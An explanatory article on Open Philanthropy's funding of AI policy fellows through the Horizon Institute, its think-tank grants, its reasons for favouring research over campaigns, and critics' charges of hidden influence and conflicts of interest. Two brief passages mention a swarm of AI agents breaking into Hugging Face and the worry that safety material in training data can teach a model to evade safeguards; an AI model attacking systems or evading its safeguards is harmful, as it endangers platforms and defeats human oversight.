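# Open Philanthropy's Funding of AI Policy Staff in Washington, and Its Critics

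## How Open Philanthropy's money puts AI specialists in government offices

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaking organisation that has, since 2022, funded specialists in artificial intelligence to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and Washington think tanks. Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give through a foundation called Good Ventures, and Open Philanthropy recommends which grants it should make. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Grantable's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a profile compiled from tax filings and other public records.

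Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with given resources and that supplied much of the early funding for AI safety. It shares the movement's worry about catastrophic risk, the risk that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. It gets specialists into government mainly through the Horizon Institute for Public Service (Horizon), a Washington nonprofit that trains them as fellows and helps them find temporary posts. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) portrayed the fellows as part of an influence network. Campaigners for a pause in AI development have a different complaint, that Open Philanthropy kept its money from grassroots advocacy.

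### From the donor to the desk

Horizon runs a placement fellowship, in which a specialist works for a limited time in a public office or think tank and an outside body pays the salary.

Moskovitz and Tuna fund Good Ventures, which pays the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. Good Ventures has almost no staff to review those recommendations. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 lists no employee who earned more than $50,000 and shows $14.4 million in expenses for outside grant administration.

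Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces the Horizon fellowship's terms for the 2027 cohort. Horizon selects the fellows using written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. From January to March, they train part-time and remotely on how the federal government works and on skills such as memo writing. They are matched with offices in April and May. Fellows decide which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and prepares them for interviews. The offices make the offers, and most fellows get more than one. Once a fellow starts work, usually in the summer, Horizon pays the salary and benefits, and the host office directs and supervises all the fellow's work. A normal term lasts twelve months, with a possible second term. Junior fellows serve for six months and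 are placed only at think tanks.

Formally, Open Philanthropy has no say over which person goes to which office or what they do there, but it can decide whether the programme exists and how big it is. Horizon also has a written policy on donor influence. Its co-founder and executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon turns down donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes from the fellowship.

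### A trial run, then a separate institute

Zwetsloot came to the idea through hiring for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank he helped launch. He met applicants who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that hiring them was risky and that it was often easier to teach a policy person the basics of AI. There were few programmes he could send the technical applicants to.

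Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, already knew Zwetsloot and agreed to try a fellowship. Zwetsloot had never run a fellowship and had no registered charity, so Open Philanthropy housed the project itself. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, told Politico that the organisers worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up a legal entity and pay fellows directly. Levine said that even during that period, Open Philanthropy played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. Zwetsloot also says he ran the project independently.

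The first cohort was called the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for it in January 2022, and Good Ventures lists the same entry among its own grants, in *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. The money went through fewer intermediaries that year, because the grants went directly to individual fellows and some of their hosts, with the rest covering the programme's running costs.

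Both pages list the fifteen fellows and their placements. Two went to Congress, one to the office of Senator Martin Heinrich and one to a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee. Three went to the executive branch, one each to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Department of Health and Human Services, and the Pentagon's policy office. The other ten went to think tanks and similar nonprofits, including the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Several of the fifteen worked on biosecurity rather than AI, so the first round put fairly few AI specialists in government. But by October 2023, Politico could name four senators with a Horizon fellow in their personal office.

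Horizon was founded in 2022. Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile based on the institute's tax returns, shows that Horizon's first board had three voting members and that the institute counted only one of them as independent. The other two were Zwetsloot and his co-founder, Joan Gass.

### Horizon's money since 2022

Good Ventures reported a grant of $11,837,990 to Horizon for general support. Grant databases list it under 2023 because the foundation's tax year ran from July 2022 to June 2023, but Horizon almost certainly received the money before the end of 2022. Horizon's income for the 2022 calendar year was $11,937,990, exactly the sum of this grant and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a related body.

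The same return allows a second check. A young charity must report the amount its large private donors gave beyond 2% of its total support. Horizon reported $11,599,230, and 2% of its support was $238,760. Together these equal $11,837,990, the size of one very large gift. In its first year, Horizon lived entirely on money from Open Philanthropy's side. Its expenses were only $222,005, and it ended the year with about $11.8 million in cash.

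Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship* lists a stipend of $113,000 for each fellow in the 2026 cohort, plus $15,000 for health care and $3,000 for professional development. At that total of $131,000 per fellow, the $11.8 million grant would cover about 90 fellow-years before overheads. The real number must be lower. The 2022 cohort cost about $191,000 per fellow, including training and other costs, and the 2027 terms ($130,000, $17,000 and $3,000 for the same three items) raise the direct cost alone to $150,000, or about 79 fellow-years.

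The sources of Horizon's later funding are harder to trace. Siviq lists its revenue as $4.35 million in 2023 and $13.09 million in 2024, and its spending as $4.21 million and $5.24 million in those years. By the end of 2024 Horizon held net assets of $19.9 million, enough for nearly four years of spending at that year's rate, so it no longer depended on the next grant to survive.

For 2024, Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.53 million from National Philanthropic Trust, $3.40 million from Vanguard Charitable and $300,000 from Daffy, a total of $11.2 million, or about 86% of Horizon's revenue that year. All three are charities that sponsor donor-advised funds. A donor puts money in an account at the charity, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later advises the charity where to send it. The money legally belongs to the charity by then, so the charity reports the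 grant under its own name. Horizon may well know who advised the grants, but the public copy of its tax return withholds contributors' names. The stated purposes of the grants, such as National Philanthropic Trust's "health", don't help much to identify the donors either.

Moskovitz and Tuna may have supplied most of this money or none of it. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy was always meant to be one of several funders, that its launch grants gave Horizon some runway, and that the institute now had to raise money widely. The magazine named the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation as other supporters. The filings are equally consistent with that plan having worked and with the original donors having switched to a less visible route. Grantable lists no second grant from Good Ventures through 2024, which rules out another direct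 grant but not indirect funding. When Politico asked in 2023, Levine declined to give a total for spending on fellows since the first grant, calling the number "in flux", and Zwetsloot did not say what share of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy.

Grantable lists $6.45 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation under 2022, but Horizon's income that year was too small to include it. It can't all belong to 2023 either, since Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* puts total contributions that year at $3.93 million. Grantable's total of $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024 is therefore probably too high.

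### The legal footing

Outside pay for government fellows is legal and fairly common. According to Politico, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits such as Horizon cover the salaries of fellows in federal agencies and on Capitol Hill. That account is probably too simple for Congress, where the House and Senate also apply their own ethics rules to people who work there on outside pay. Horizon reported no lobbying on its 2022 return. Helping a senator's office draft a bill under that office's direction is different from lobbying the senator, but critics doubt that the distinction matters much when the funder cares about the bill.

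### The larger grants to think tanks

Fellowships are the smaller part of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI policy in Washington. The table compares the awards Politico reported with what Good Ventures paid in one tax year to CSET; RAND, a large research organisation that advises government; and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank on defence and foreign policy.

| Think tank | Awards reported by Politico | Paid by Good Ventures Foundation, July 2022 to June 2023 |
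|---|---|---|
| CSET (Georgetown) | $55 million before its 2019 launch; $42 million in 2021 | $17.89 million, plus $1.18 million for a biotechnology project |
| RAND | $5.5 million for AI (April 2023); $10 million for biosecurity (May 2023) | $5.5 million, $10 million, $10.5 million and $0.67 million |
| Center for a New American Security | Several grants, one of them in 2020 for the researcher Paul Scharre | $1.53 million |

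The two columns overlap and shouldn't be added together, since a payment in one year may be an instalment of an earlier award. RAND received $26.7 million in that tax year, well above the $15.5 million that Politico counted. CSET's two awards total $97 million, more than six times the $14.7 million that can be traced from Good Ventures to the 2022 fellowship and Horizon combined.

The two kinds of grant also support people at the same institutions. Horizon has placed fellows at RAND and CSET, and Good Ventures' tax return lists small fellowship payments to host think tanks, such as $92,000 to Brookings and $45,000 to the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Think tank fellows write research that congressional staff may or may not read, while a fellow in a senator's office attends the meetings. Fellows in congressional offices are therefore more relevant to concerns about direct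 access to legislation, though they have received much less of the money.

### Why offices accept the help

The offices take fellows because they have few AI specialists of their own. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, reported in October that no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to become the first, with a fellow on his personal staff for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Moran said that in other offices, the person who handles AI does so as "one of multiple things". The House's technical knowledge is mostly held by committee staff, who brief members, and the majority party hires most of those staff. Members outside the relevant committees have little technical help available to them.

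Irwin's finding covers only staff whom House members hire themselves, so it excludes the Senate and fellows on outside salaries. A fellowship can supply someone to do a job that Congress hasn't created.

Pay is part of the reason for the shortage. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation written for prospective donors, also cites slow and confusing government hiring, and estimates that less than 1% of AI PhD graduates enter government. Horizon tries to set stipends high enough that people can afford to come and low enough that they might stay on a government salary afterwards. In 2023 most fellows earned a base of $105,000. The 2027 base is 24% higher, and a new senior grade starts at $190,000, so Horizon now seems to give more weight to attracting people. It has also added the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, a faster route into the executive branch for people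 who already have substantial work experience.

Like Horizon, TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) fund technology fellows in Congress, and both Zwetsloot and Levine cited them to Politico as precedents. But according to Cause IQ, Horizon has itself given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the AAAS, as well as $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists for fellowships. Zwetsloot considers all such programmes a stopgap, too small to meet the need, and says the government should have permanent in-house technology expertise.

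### Placement and retention

In its July 2026 call for applicants, reproduced by Binghamton University, Horizon said that its matching rate was nearly 100% and that over 90% of alumni had moved into full-time policy or government roles. It now has more than 100 fellows and alumni. When there were a little over 50, Founders Pledge found that every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service. The several fellows it interviewed all said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge still thought it was too early to judge the programme's effect on careers with confidence.

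These are good numbers for a career programme, but Horizon picks people who already want to work in public service, and nobody has published a comparison with similar applicants it turned down. "Policy" also includes think tanks, so an alumnus who takes a job at CSET would presumably count as a success without ever working for the government. The figures also measure careers rather than effects on policy, so a fellow who stays in Washington for ten years counts the same whether they change several laws or none.

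## Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding people and research more than campaigns

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, posted a long account of its reasons on the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 November 2024, in the thread *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024). He wanted to correct what he saw as misconceptions about what his team funded and why. Republicans had just won the presidency and both houses of Congress, and he said in a follow-up that Horizon fellows and other grantees would probably work with them more.

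### The case for people and research

The main reason Muehlhauser gave was that Open Philanthropy was unsure how large the risk from AI was, which dangers were most worrying, when the worst of them might arrive and what would help. Most of its money had therefore gone to developing talent and to basic research, such as the work of Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI.

Suppose a funder supports requiring companies to get a government license to develop the most advanced AI systems, then changes its mind two years later. A specialist it trained in the meantime is still useful, but a campaign it built around licensing is much less useful because its supporters joined to demand licensing.

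Despite this preference, Open Philanthropy also funded advocacy. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, an earlier account by Open Philanthropy, lists "research and advocacy" for intermediate goals among the things it paid for. Muehlhauser said that his team spent almost no time advocating particular policies itself but funded many groups that did.

He also pointed to limits on money, staff and knowledge. Open Philanthropy turned down most of what it saw, often because it had other priorities that quarter, and he warned that outsiders couldn't infer the reason from a rejection. That fairly describes a busy funder, but it also means outsiders can't check the reason for any particular rejection.

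The point about money has since weakened, though staff time is still scarce. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about three times the $640 million Open Philanthropy directed in 2024.

Muehlhauser argued that other donors are better suited to fund some work. Local funders are more appropriate for some policy groups outside the United States, and some organisations would rather avoid a funder with connections to AI companies. Open Philanthropy advised more than twenty other philanthropists and, in the previous year, had helped move tens of millions of dollars of their money to work on catastrophic risks. These philanthropists declined most of its recommendations, though he said the groups it recommended often found a funder eventually.

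He thought it normal for grantees to disagree with Open Philanthropy and with each other, and said that some advocated nearly opposite policies. Funding people makes such disagreement easier, because a researcher can reach an unwelcome conclusion and keep working, while a campaign that drops its central demand has little left to do. In its call for AI governance proposals, Coefficient Giving said it expected many strong applicants to hold views quite different from its staff's, but it ruled out work without major relevance to catastrophic risk.

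Muehlhauser preferred research even though he was critical of the AI companies. He wrote that they were "creating enormous risks to humanity", that their precautions were inadequate, and that whistleblowers deserved protection and praise. He wanted substantial regulation, and said that groups backed by Open Philanthropy regularly proposed rules that nearly all the leading companies opposed.

In January 2025 he added about thirty links to staff and grantees criticising the companies. Most led to individuals' posts on X, which are weaker evidence than official statements from the organisations. He withdrew two after a reader questioned whether Open Philanthropy had funded the journalists who wrote them.

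### Public warnings and quiet work

Muehlhauser returned to the thread on 3 December 2024 to give his personal view, prompted by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky says that if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, everyone dies. Muehlhauser said he had believed something close to this since 2010, namely that if it is built under anything like current conditions, probably everyone dies or loses nearly all power. He based this view on his own reasoning alone, and was more agnostic when he also gave weight to other people's opinions.

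He thought people who agreed with Yudkowsky should make their arguments loudly and repeatedly, because the greatest barrier to reducing the risk was a lack of political will. But he also thought public argument could achieve only so much while the evidence was unclear and AI had caused few deaths. Most concrete progress, he wrote, had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly out of public view. He gave five examples, and they have fared differently since:

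- A network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes still exist, but Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that they have had trouble keeping staff. The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, estimates that it needs about $84 million a year to do its job and blames inertia and low political interest for the shortfall. (Caleb Watney now runs Coefficient Giving's work on U.S. AI policy.)
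- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This was a draft when Muehlhauser wrote, and the EU published the final version in July 2025.
- Companies' "responsible scaling policies", in which a developer promises stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. These were still in use in March 2025, when Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had said their models were approaching risk thresholds for help with biological weapons. The companies write these policies themselves and can loosen them.
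- Export controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Trump administration has since allowed Nvidia to sell China some chips that the controls used to block, and Watney mentions a loophole in enforcement that the government opened by accident and left open for months.
- Technical safety research. This has grown. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its own spending on such research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

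The American measures that needed the government's continued interest have done worst, which fits Muehlhauser's point about political will.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, replied to Muehlhauser that the quiet efforts might have done more harm than good. (Open Philanthropy had earlier cut some of his organisation's funding.) He thought the chip controls were helping to drive an arms race with China, and that the companies' policies had delayed regulation that didn't depend on the companies. He also thought President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked within weeks of this exchange, had made the subject partisan by mixing near-term harms with extinction. Habryka stressed that he wasn't confident, but he suspected the work had gone wrong partly because people did it in private and often couldn't state their real motives.

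Muehlhauser's list doesn't really answer this, because it shows what people managed to do while political will was low, and he had already called low political will the main obstacle. If he was right, money spent on raising it might have made the quiet work more effective. Berger reported that there was less appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023, and that California's governor had vetoed a bill requiring developers to assess risks before release. The bill failed even though the experts were available by then.

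The list does support the narrower claim that expertise has to exist before anyone urgently needs it. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the two main outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the attack was Redwood Research, which Smith says Coefficient Giving helped to start and still funds. A public campaign couldn't have supplied those analysts. But an attack like that also gives campaigners the kind of evidence that Muehlhauser said they lacked in 2024.

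### Good Ventures' preferences

Some commenters suspected that Moskovitz and Tuna's preferences shaped the grants as much as any judgment of merit. They could point to Good Ventures' 2024 announcement that it was leaving a handful of areas that together made up less than 5% of its annual giving, including the welfare of wild animals and of farmed invertebrates such as shrimp. Good Ventures said it was stretched too thin and wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders felt "more bought in" to. It added that Open Philanthropy's staff hadn't made the decision, and that the decision didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work.

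Muehlhauser had written in his post that AI policy work with conservative audiences was urgent and neglected, and that he recommended such projects to "several funders". A commenter called Jason then noticed that he hadn't said Good Ventures was one of them. Five days later Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He said the boundary was fuzzy and might move. Another commenter asked which kinds he meant, but he didn't answer in the thread.

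Muehlhauser didn't think the restriction should change what people did. His team had searched for years for good right-of-center projects and found few, while other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for them. Habryka replied that the funder's choices had partly caused the shortage, since founders have less reason to start a group that the largest donor won't support. I expect both effects in any field with one dominant donor, and the exchange doesn't show which was larger. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy said that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy grants, case by case.

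How much these preferences matter depends on how much of the money comes from Good Ventures. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this wasn't true, including for his own team. Habryka stood by 95% as his best guess for the whole organisation, but conceded that the share in AI governance could be much lower and that he knew less about that area.

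Berger later gave an official figure, saying that funders other than Good Ventures accounted for about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy "raised or directed" in 2024. By that figure Habryka was wrong, but the difference may come mostly from how the money was counted. Fifteen per cent of $640 million is $96 million. In 2024 Open Philanthropy also launched a pooled fund against lead poisoning, which had raised $104 million to spend over four years. If Good Ventures gave a fifth of that, as Habryka guessed, other donors gave about $83 million. Counting only one year's worth of that $83 million would cut the outside share for 2024 to about 6%, close to Habryka's estimate.

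The share from outside donors has grown since then. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion, including over $200 million from other donors. It hasn't published a separate figure for AI governance, so outsiders can't determine how much of its funding in that area comes from other donors, which is the most important part of the dispute here.

Even at 80%, one couple can decide whether a small field gets serious money. Berger acknowledged in his review of 2024 that the division of grants among causes matched what his leadership would advise without constraints less closely than it used to. Habryka suspected that staff would misjudge the value of grants wherever Good Ventures had strong views about reputation, because they needed to stay in agreement with it. But nobody in the thread produced evidence that Good Ventures had blocked grassroots AI campaigning, and the restriction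 Muehlhauser admitted to was about right-of-center advocacy.

### The campaigns it did fund

Open Philanthropy does fund campaigns where it is more certain, as one would expect if uncertainty is why it avoids them elsewhere. In the 2025 letter, Berger recalls that in the early and mid-2010s many academics believed zoning restrictions were raising housing costs, but almost no organisers were trying to change them. He made some small grants to groups such as California YIMBY (for "yes in my back yard") and to the first YIMBYtown conference, which were enough to make Open Philanthropy the new movement's biggest funder. Its grantees later helped to win a New York zoning package that the city expects to produce 80,000 homes over fifteen years.

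Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme has relied heavily on campaigns that press companies to change how their suppliers treat animals. Berger reported that one grantee, the Open Wing Alliance, secured 141 cage-free commitments for egg-laying hens in 2024. *Cool things our global health wellbeing grantees accomplished in 2024* also describes a successful campaign for a new welfare standard among British retailers, which Open Philanthropy expected to improve conditions for 350 million chickens.

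Housing and cage-free campaigns have clearer goals than AI campaigns, which explains much of the difference. A housing campaigner can ask a city to allow more homes, and outsiders can check whether a company has kept a cage-free commitment. Equivalent demands in AI can go out of date quickly, and campaigners might then have to oppose what they had asked for. In Watney's example, safety researchers mostly agreed two or three years ago that developers should include alignment research in training data, so that models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is now the opposite, because the same material can teach a model to evade the safeguards it describes.

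I don't think this applies to a pause, though, because a pause is easy to state and fairly easy to understand. Open Philanthropy's doubts must be about whether a pause is wise or achievable, and that needs its own argument, which Muehlhauser didn't give. Pause advocates can also argue from the same uncertainty that if nobody knows how dangerous the next systems will be, more time is worth having.

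The early housing grants were also small bets on groups that, by Berger's account, didn't all look promising. He says in his letter that Coefficient Giving funds a range of approaches in AI too and has no single theory of how to make AI go well. A funder with that attitude would normally give a little money to grassroots advocacy as well, unless it thought the advocacy could do real damage.

The best reason for treating AI differently is probably the damage a bad campaign could do. Watney warns that if voters associate an idea with one faction, the other side will often define itself by opposing it. A clumsy housing campaign might lose a zoning vote, but a clumsy AI campaign could turn one party against a whole class of safety rules for years. However, Habryka blamed the same kind of backlash on the executive order, which came from officials and experts rather than protesters, so public campaigns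 aren't the only source of this risk.

Timing also matters. Housing already had academics but lacked organisers. According to the 2025 letter, AI safety was short of both talent and strategic clarity when Open Philanthropy began funding it in 2015, so the money went mainly to training and early research centres. That shortage explains the first several years of funding well, but it is a less persuasive reason in 2026, when one training programme that began with five fellows runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars each.

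### The new policy team

Coefficient Giving has reorganised this work. Its *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced on 9 July that Watney would oversee U.S. AI policy, government relations and a fund for economic growth. He had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Open Philanthropy supported early on. Muehlhauser, who helped recruit him, now runs a team for AI governance and international policy. That team may still make some U.S. grants, but the plan is for Watney to take over all of them eventually.

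Watney accepts the argument from uncertainty but uses it to support a more active programme. Since nobody knows which rules will be right, he wants institutions that can notice new facts and correct mistakes. He also thinks that policy changes in bursts, as it did after Sputnik and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Before the next burst, he wants technically competent people involved in policymaking and legislative language already drafted. This is close to the reasoning behind the Horizon fellowships. He adds that if the evidence starts arriving quickly, funders should be ready to back, within a couple of years, measures that would seem radical today.

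Coalitions now get more attention than they did in Muehlhauser's post. Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, a job notice with a deadline of 2 August 2026, asks for people who understand how civil society coalitions form and who can build support for AI governance that "survives changes in power".

According to the same notice, "new AI policy grantmakers" will allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, and sometimes substantially more. It is unclear whether that figure is for each grantmaker or for all the new ones together. If it is for each, five grantmakers with $30 million apiece would direct $150 million a year, about as much as Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety research in 2025.

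More money for coalitions might not include any for grassroots advocacy. Watney's examples of institutions worth building include a stronger Congress, independent auditors, an accident investigator for AI, and think tanks across the political spectrum, but no mass-membership or protest groups. He suggests that the next burst of lawmaking could follow a major cyberattack, proof of misbehaviour inside a company's own systems, a child safety crisis or a sudden leap by a Chinese laboratory. He says change might instead come at a tipping point after years of progress, but doesn't discuss whether public pressure could bring it about.

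## The Politico reports and the charge of hidden influence

Brendan Bordelon, who covers technology lobbying for Politico, published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* on 13 October 2023. Congress was starting work on AI legislation, and Bordelon found Horizon fellows in several of the offices most important to that work.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to lead on AI: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. All three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who was proposing licensing for advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked for two congressional committees and for the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

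Politico asked the congressional offices what their fellows did.

| Office | Its account of the fellow's work |
|---|---|
| Heinrich | Always works under senior aides; the senator decides policy |
| Young | Mostly biosecurity, with limited involvement in AI policy |
| Blumenthal | Would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan |
| Rounds | No reply |
| House Science Committee | Works on AI under the direction of policy staff |
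| Senate Commerce Committee | Worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes AI research provisions; the committee later hired the fellow full-time |

Open Philanthropy told applicants on its web page that fellows would help draft legislation and educate members of Congress. Photographs show at least two fellows, from the offices of Senators Rounds and Heinrich, at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023.

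The claim that they "took over Washington" is an inference from that access. Bordelon produced no draft, amendment or witness to show that a fellow had changed a bill to suit Open Philanthropy. The closest he came to such evidence was Blumenthal's office, which had both a fellow and a licensing plan and wouldn't discuss the connection. But the plan is easy to explain without the fellow. Blumenthal wrote it with Josh Hawley, a Republican whom Politico did not list as having a fellow, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already urged Congress to adopt licensing. Still, congressional offices rarely reveal who wrote which clause, so a reporter could easily miss this kind of influence if it existed.

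The most specific evidence of someone pressing for a policy concerns Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND. In April 2023, the month Open Philanthropy made its AI grant to RAND, he emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. Alstott, who was not a Horizon fellow, wrote that he had already shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said this was because the proposal wasn't final, and that its rules stop funders from influencing its conclusions. Nothing in the email shows that Open Philanthropy asked for the proposal.

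### Who knew who was paying

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. He wanted full disclosure and asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby using an apparently separate foundation to put foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

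A few days later, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) went further and described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence". That is too strong, because Open Philanthropy had published its 2022 grant with the fellows' names and placements, and Politico took much of its list from Horizon's website.

Skaggs has a better case about what people who met the fellows knew. Someone who met Heinrich's fellow might hear of Horizon but would have to look up who funded it. Zwetsloot replied that Horizon now operated independently and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. That answers a charge of control but not Skaggs's call for disclosure. The disclosure problem has probably grown since then, because most of Horizon's 2024 income came through donor-advised funds that conceal the original donor.

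Horizon was fairly open about its funding in 2023 compared with other groups, whose money was harder to trace. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, described the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which got its money from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance. Another new group, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance, and had already met two dozen lawmakers.

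### Whether Horizon selected for belief

Horizon and Open Philanthropy both told Politico they didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Politico found a document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, which said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". The document also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and didn't expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer had this language.

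The document shows that Open Philanthropy welcomed people who cared about its subject, but not that it required them to hold particular beliefs, since someone can be interested in catastrophic risk and conclude that the danger is exaggerated. Even without such a requirement, a funder can end up with like-minded fellows, because people who already share its worries are the most likely to hear about the programme and apply.

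Later evidence mostly supports Horizon. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that some fellows have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing overly burdensome regulation. It also quoted an anonymous person close to Horizon who said fellows disagreed about effective altruism and export controls. The essays are better evidence than the anonymous source, but a few dissenters can't show what most fellows think.

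### Financial ties to the companies

Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, thought the arrangement was a conflict of interest regardless of what the fellows believed. He said congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, and shouldn't draft laws or educate lawmakers where their backers might benefit. In his view, the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress".

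Politico documented these links with the two leading AI companies as of 2023:

- Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Levine said this was a grant for safety work and not an investment.
- Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016, and the two companies shared a board member.
- Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.
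- Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's four-person board. Levine said he had no financial interest in the company.
- Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He had once shared a home with her brother Dario, the chief executive.

Karnofsky also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025), and later joined Anthropic. He has said publicly that he has a financial interest in both companies through his wife.

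Levine told Politico that it was "misguided" to think that Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees were motivated by money, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Both statements may well be true, and it is hard to see why someone worth nearly $19 billion would build a fellowship programme to improve one investment. But conflict-of-interest rules don't normally depend on motive. Even an honest judge can't hear a case involving a company in which they own shares. Stretton's rule also covers policy interests, which Open Philanthropy openly had and Levine's answer did not address.

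Stretton's rule would be very hard to apply, though, because almost anyone who pays for an AI fellow has some view about AI policy. Enforcing it strictly would end most outside fellowships on the subject and leave offices short of the expertise they accepted fellows to get.

### The Anthropic stake since 2023

Anthropic has since become far more valuable. It went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). At that price, even 0.2% of the company would be worth $3 billion.

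*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a long extract from the New York Times's report that day. Levine, now speaking for Moskovitz and Tuna, told the Times that the couple had moved their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling it. The Times valued the stake at "billions of dollars", and Levine wouldn't name the nonprofit.

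Bass (2026), a critic writing on X in September, named Good Ventures Foundation as the holder and put the stake at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million in early 2025. At the listing price, $7.7 billion would be about half a percent of Anthropic, which is plausible for an early investor. But Bass was arguing for a congressional investigation, and Levine hasn't confirmed the holder. The better evidence supports only that an unnamed nonprofit holds a stake worth billions.

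The transfer keeps Moskovitz's 2023 promise, at least regarding personal profit. But if the nonprofit pays for AI policy work, the conflict remains, because a higher Anthropic share price would mean more money for the people who advise on how to regulate Anthropic. Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies was starting to depend on how highly investors valued them.

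Moskovitz told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. A slowdown would probably hurt the share price, so he doesn't sound like someone trying to protect it. Still, calling for a slowdown is a much smaller sacrifice than selling the shares.

In October 2026 Coefficient Giving accepted part of the critics' argument. It will give any equity it receives from future investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bed nets. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says the purpose is to keep AI policy work "credibly independent". By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies Coefficient Giving funds.

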